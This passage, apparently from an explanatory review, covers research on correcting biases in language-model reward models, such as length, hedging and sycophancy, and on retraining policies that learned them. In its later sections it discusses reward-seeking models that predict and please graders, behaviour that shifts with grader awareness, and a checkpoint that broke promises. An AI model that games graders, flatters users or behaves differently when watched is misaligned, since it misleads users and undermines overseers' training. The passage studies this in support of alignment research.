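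Shapira and colleagues did not test their own correction. They say that reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector, and that the more important question is whether developers can do so without losing the other benefits of preference training. Their theorem shows that the penalty is the smallest change that meets the constraint, but not how much better the answers would be than with a cruder penalty. The constraint is also modest, because if the starting model agrees with half of users' mistakes, the corrected policy will too.

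### Removing a direction from the reward model's activations

*One Bias After Another* tests a correction inside the reward model. To correct for length, the researchers record the model's activations at the last token of long correct solutions and of short correct solutions to the same problems. They average each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents length. Before the final layer turns an activation h into a score, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

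h′ = h − α · (p·h) · p

With α = 1, the edit removes the component completely. If the final layer is linear, the edit changes the score in proportion to p·h, so it acts like a penalty whose detector comes from the reward model itself. It can also act as a bonus, so the same procedure applies to DeBERTa, which favoured long solutions, and to the four newer models, which gave them lower scores. A fixed length penalty would have made the newer models worse.

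The method needs no retraining. The paper used 500 examples to find the directions for most of its datasets. The table shows results before and after the edit. The first two columns give the share of school maths problems on which each model chose a correct solution over an incorrect one. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy across four datasets, in percentage points, when the correct answer expresses uncertainty.

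| Reward model | Correct solution is short | Correct solution is long | Loss from sounding unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

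Three of the newer models became much better at recognising long correct solutions, with almost no change on short ones. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on long solutions fell to about chance, which suggests that it had been choosing them for their length and that removing this bias didn't give it the ability to judge whether they were correct.

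The uncertainty edit nearly eliminated the penalty for hesitant answers, but it also weakened a reasonable preference. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B always scored a plainly stated correct answer above a hesitant version of the same answer on school maths problems it judged correctly. After the edit, it did so only 59.9% of the time. For the order of options, the edit cut DeBERTa's gap on school maths from 37.2 points to 8.7, but Skywork-Llama-8B's only fell from 24.3 to 19.1.

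Removing a whole direction can also discard useful information. In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked which label each reward model favoured. Ideally, a model should favour high confidence on the questions it can answer correctly. The full edit raised the correlation between favouring high confidence and answering correctly from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35. Developers would therefore have to tune the edit for each reward model.

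Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit, and no edit lowered the accuracy of any of the four newer models by more than 1.9 points. The paper concludes that the edits don't significantly harm the reward models, but any loss clearly below five points would have passed its test. Five points is roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so a developer might well object to a loss that passes.

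The researchers also used the corrected reward models for best-of-N sampling, with 64 answers per prompt. On school maths, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but this gain came entirely from DeBERTa, and accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less for the other four reward models. The researchers did not train a policy against the corrected rewards.

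The same experiment tested a rival correction from Huang and colleagues (2025), which estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On general instructions, it cut the average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to different prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the average was 0.116, slightly higher than the 0.10 without any correction. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both depend on differences between answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure made the correction look much better than it was.

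### Why agreement resisted the edit

The researchers built a direction for agreement in the same way, from answers that accepted a user's suggestion and answers that rejected it. Removing it often made reward models less likely to favour wrong suggestions, but usually made them less likely to accept correct ones too. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B sided with wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But on questions it had got wrong without help, it accepted correct suggestions only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. On school maths, AllenAI-Llama-8B sided with wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and accepted correct ones less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

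*One Bias After Another* attributes this to overlap between agreement and useful information in the reward model's activations. To test this explanation, the researchers trained linear classifiers on those activations to separate different kinds of answer. Classifiers trained to separate long answers from short ones scored between 0.84 and 1.00, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those trained to separate agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a correct one scored only between 0.49 and 0.77.

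The reward models had no clear direction for mistaken agreement, so the researchers could only remove agreement in general. Similarly, an edit that removed a preference for chocolate would also affect brownie recipes, where chocolate belongs. Agreement is a mistake only when the user is wrong, and a reward model that could reliably detect this would need less correction. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose also requires knowing whether the user is right, but developers can get that information from outside the reward model, for example by using questions with known answers.

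### Adding counterexamples to the comparisons

Developers can also retrain the reward model on comparisons in which the feature loses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests this with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered versions of existing examples to the training data. The researchers took pairs from the original training data in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it, for instance by filling it with jargon, and kept the original winner as the better answer. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, along with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data varied.

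This method needs a way to label the feature and a language model to write the new answers, but no new human votes. The researchers assumed that a losing answer would still lose with jargon added. That assumption is usually safe for jargon but less so for lists, because people often like them. Turning a losing answer into a clear list might make it better than the winner, and the new pair would then teach the reward model to prefer the worse answer.

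The new pairs also correct the bias only weakly. Suppose the original winner is two points better than the loser, and the reward model wrongly gives half a point for jargon. It still scores the winner 1.5 points above the jargon-filled loser and predicts the right verdict with 82% confidence. The strength of the correction is proportional to the remaining 18%. Comparing the losing answer with its jargon-filled version would produce a correction more than three times as strong, but the researchers would have needed people to judge which version was better.

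Even so, the reward models improved on average. After the repair, they disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The rate at which they favoured the version with more of the feature had differed from the human rate by an average of 20.5 percentage points, and this gap fell to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, barely changed.

The average hides large differences between features. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With only 100 test pairs per feature, the smaller changes may be due to chance. The paper's plausible explanation for the increases is that, before the repair, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophancy less often,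 so training them against these features moved them further from people's preferences.

Developers should therefore compare a reward model's preferences with people's before correcting it. Even then, counterexamples that always reject the agreeing response are poorly suited to correcting a bias towards agreement, because the reward models' main fault was favouring flattery on the wrong prompts. Correcting that would take examples in which the agreeing response is preferred when the user is right and rejected when the user is wrong.

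Correcting data on a larger scale can also overcorrect a bias, as happened with length in the newer reward models in *One Bias After Another*. The edit to those models' activations served partly to undo that overcorrection.

### Retraining a policy that has learned the bias

Correcting a reward model doesn't change a policy that has already trained on it. Suppose the policy puts chocolate in 17% of its soups, and developers continue training it with a reward that neither favours nor penalises chocolate. If the KL penalty measures distance from the current policy, the amplification formula predicts that the share will stay at 17%, because a neutral reward multiplies the odds by 1. To get back to 1%, developers can restart from the model before the biased training, or penalise chocolate with βλ = 3 until the earlier increase is undone.

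That calculation predicts how often chocolate will appear on the training prompts, but not what else the policy will learn from the penalty. That may depend on why the policy was adding chocolate. If it was a fixed habit, the penalty should weaken it. But if the policy added chocolate because it predicted that graders would reward it, it could learn from the penalty that graders now mark down chocolate in soup. It would then stop adding chocolate to soup but keep doing other things it predicts graders will reward, such as putting a country's population in brackets.

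Højmark and colleagues argue that, for reward-seeking models in general, an improvement will generalise less widely if training only updates a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings than if it changes the model's aims. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong aim is to add training cases where that aim and the intended one lead to different answers. This may fail with reward-seeking because a grader scores the new cases too. A policy that correctly predicts the grader will do well on all of them and earn the same rewards as a policy whose aim is to help the user.

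When the policy predicts wrongly, it loses reward, and training could either make its predictions more accurate or weaken its tendency to rely on them. Højmark and colleagues' argument depends on training mostly doing the first. If the second is common, a varied and unpredictable set of training cases might gradually remove reward-seeking. The argument also matters only for policies that already track a grader.

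The evidence so far is indirect. As preliminary support, Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues. Training intended to make a model better aligned generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. This is what the argument predicts, but it doesn't show that the model kept the same aim. The late o3 checkpoint largely stopped breaking promises after reading that its grader rewarded honesty, which shows that changing a model's beliefs can improve its behaviour. But the researchers changed those beliefs with documents, not by penalising broken promises.

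For a more direct test, researchers could take the version of gpt-oss-120b that Højmark and colleagues trained to please graders, penalise one of its unwanted behaviours until it disappeared, and measure the model's sensitivity to beliefs about the grader before and after. If the sensitivity stayed the same, retraining would have changed what the model did without changing its aim. If the sensitivity fell, the argument would be too pessimistic, at least for that model.

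Developers can also change what the model learns from a flawed reward during training. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the behaviour the reward favours, then remove that instruction before deployment. If the prompt asks for chocolate, a model that adds it is following instructions, so the reward does less to teach it to add chocolate unasked. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest one way it could fail, since habits their models learned under one system prompt often appeared under others.
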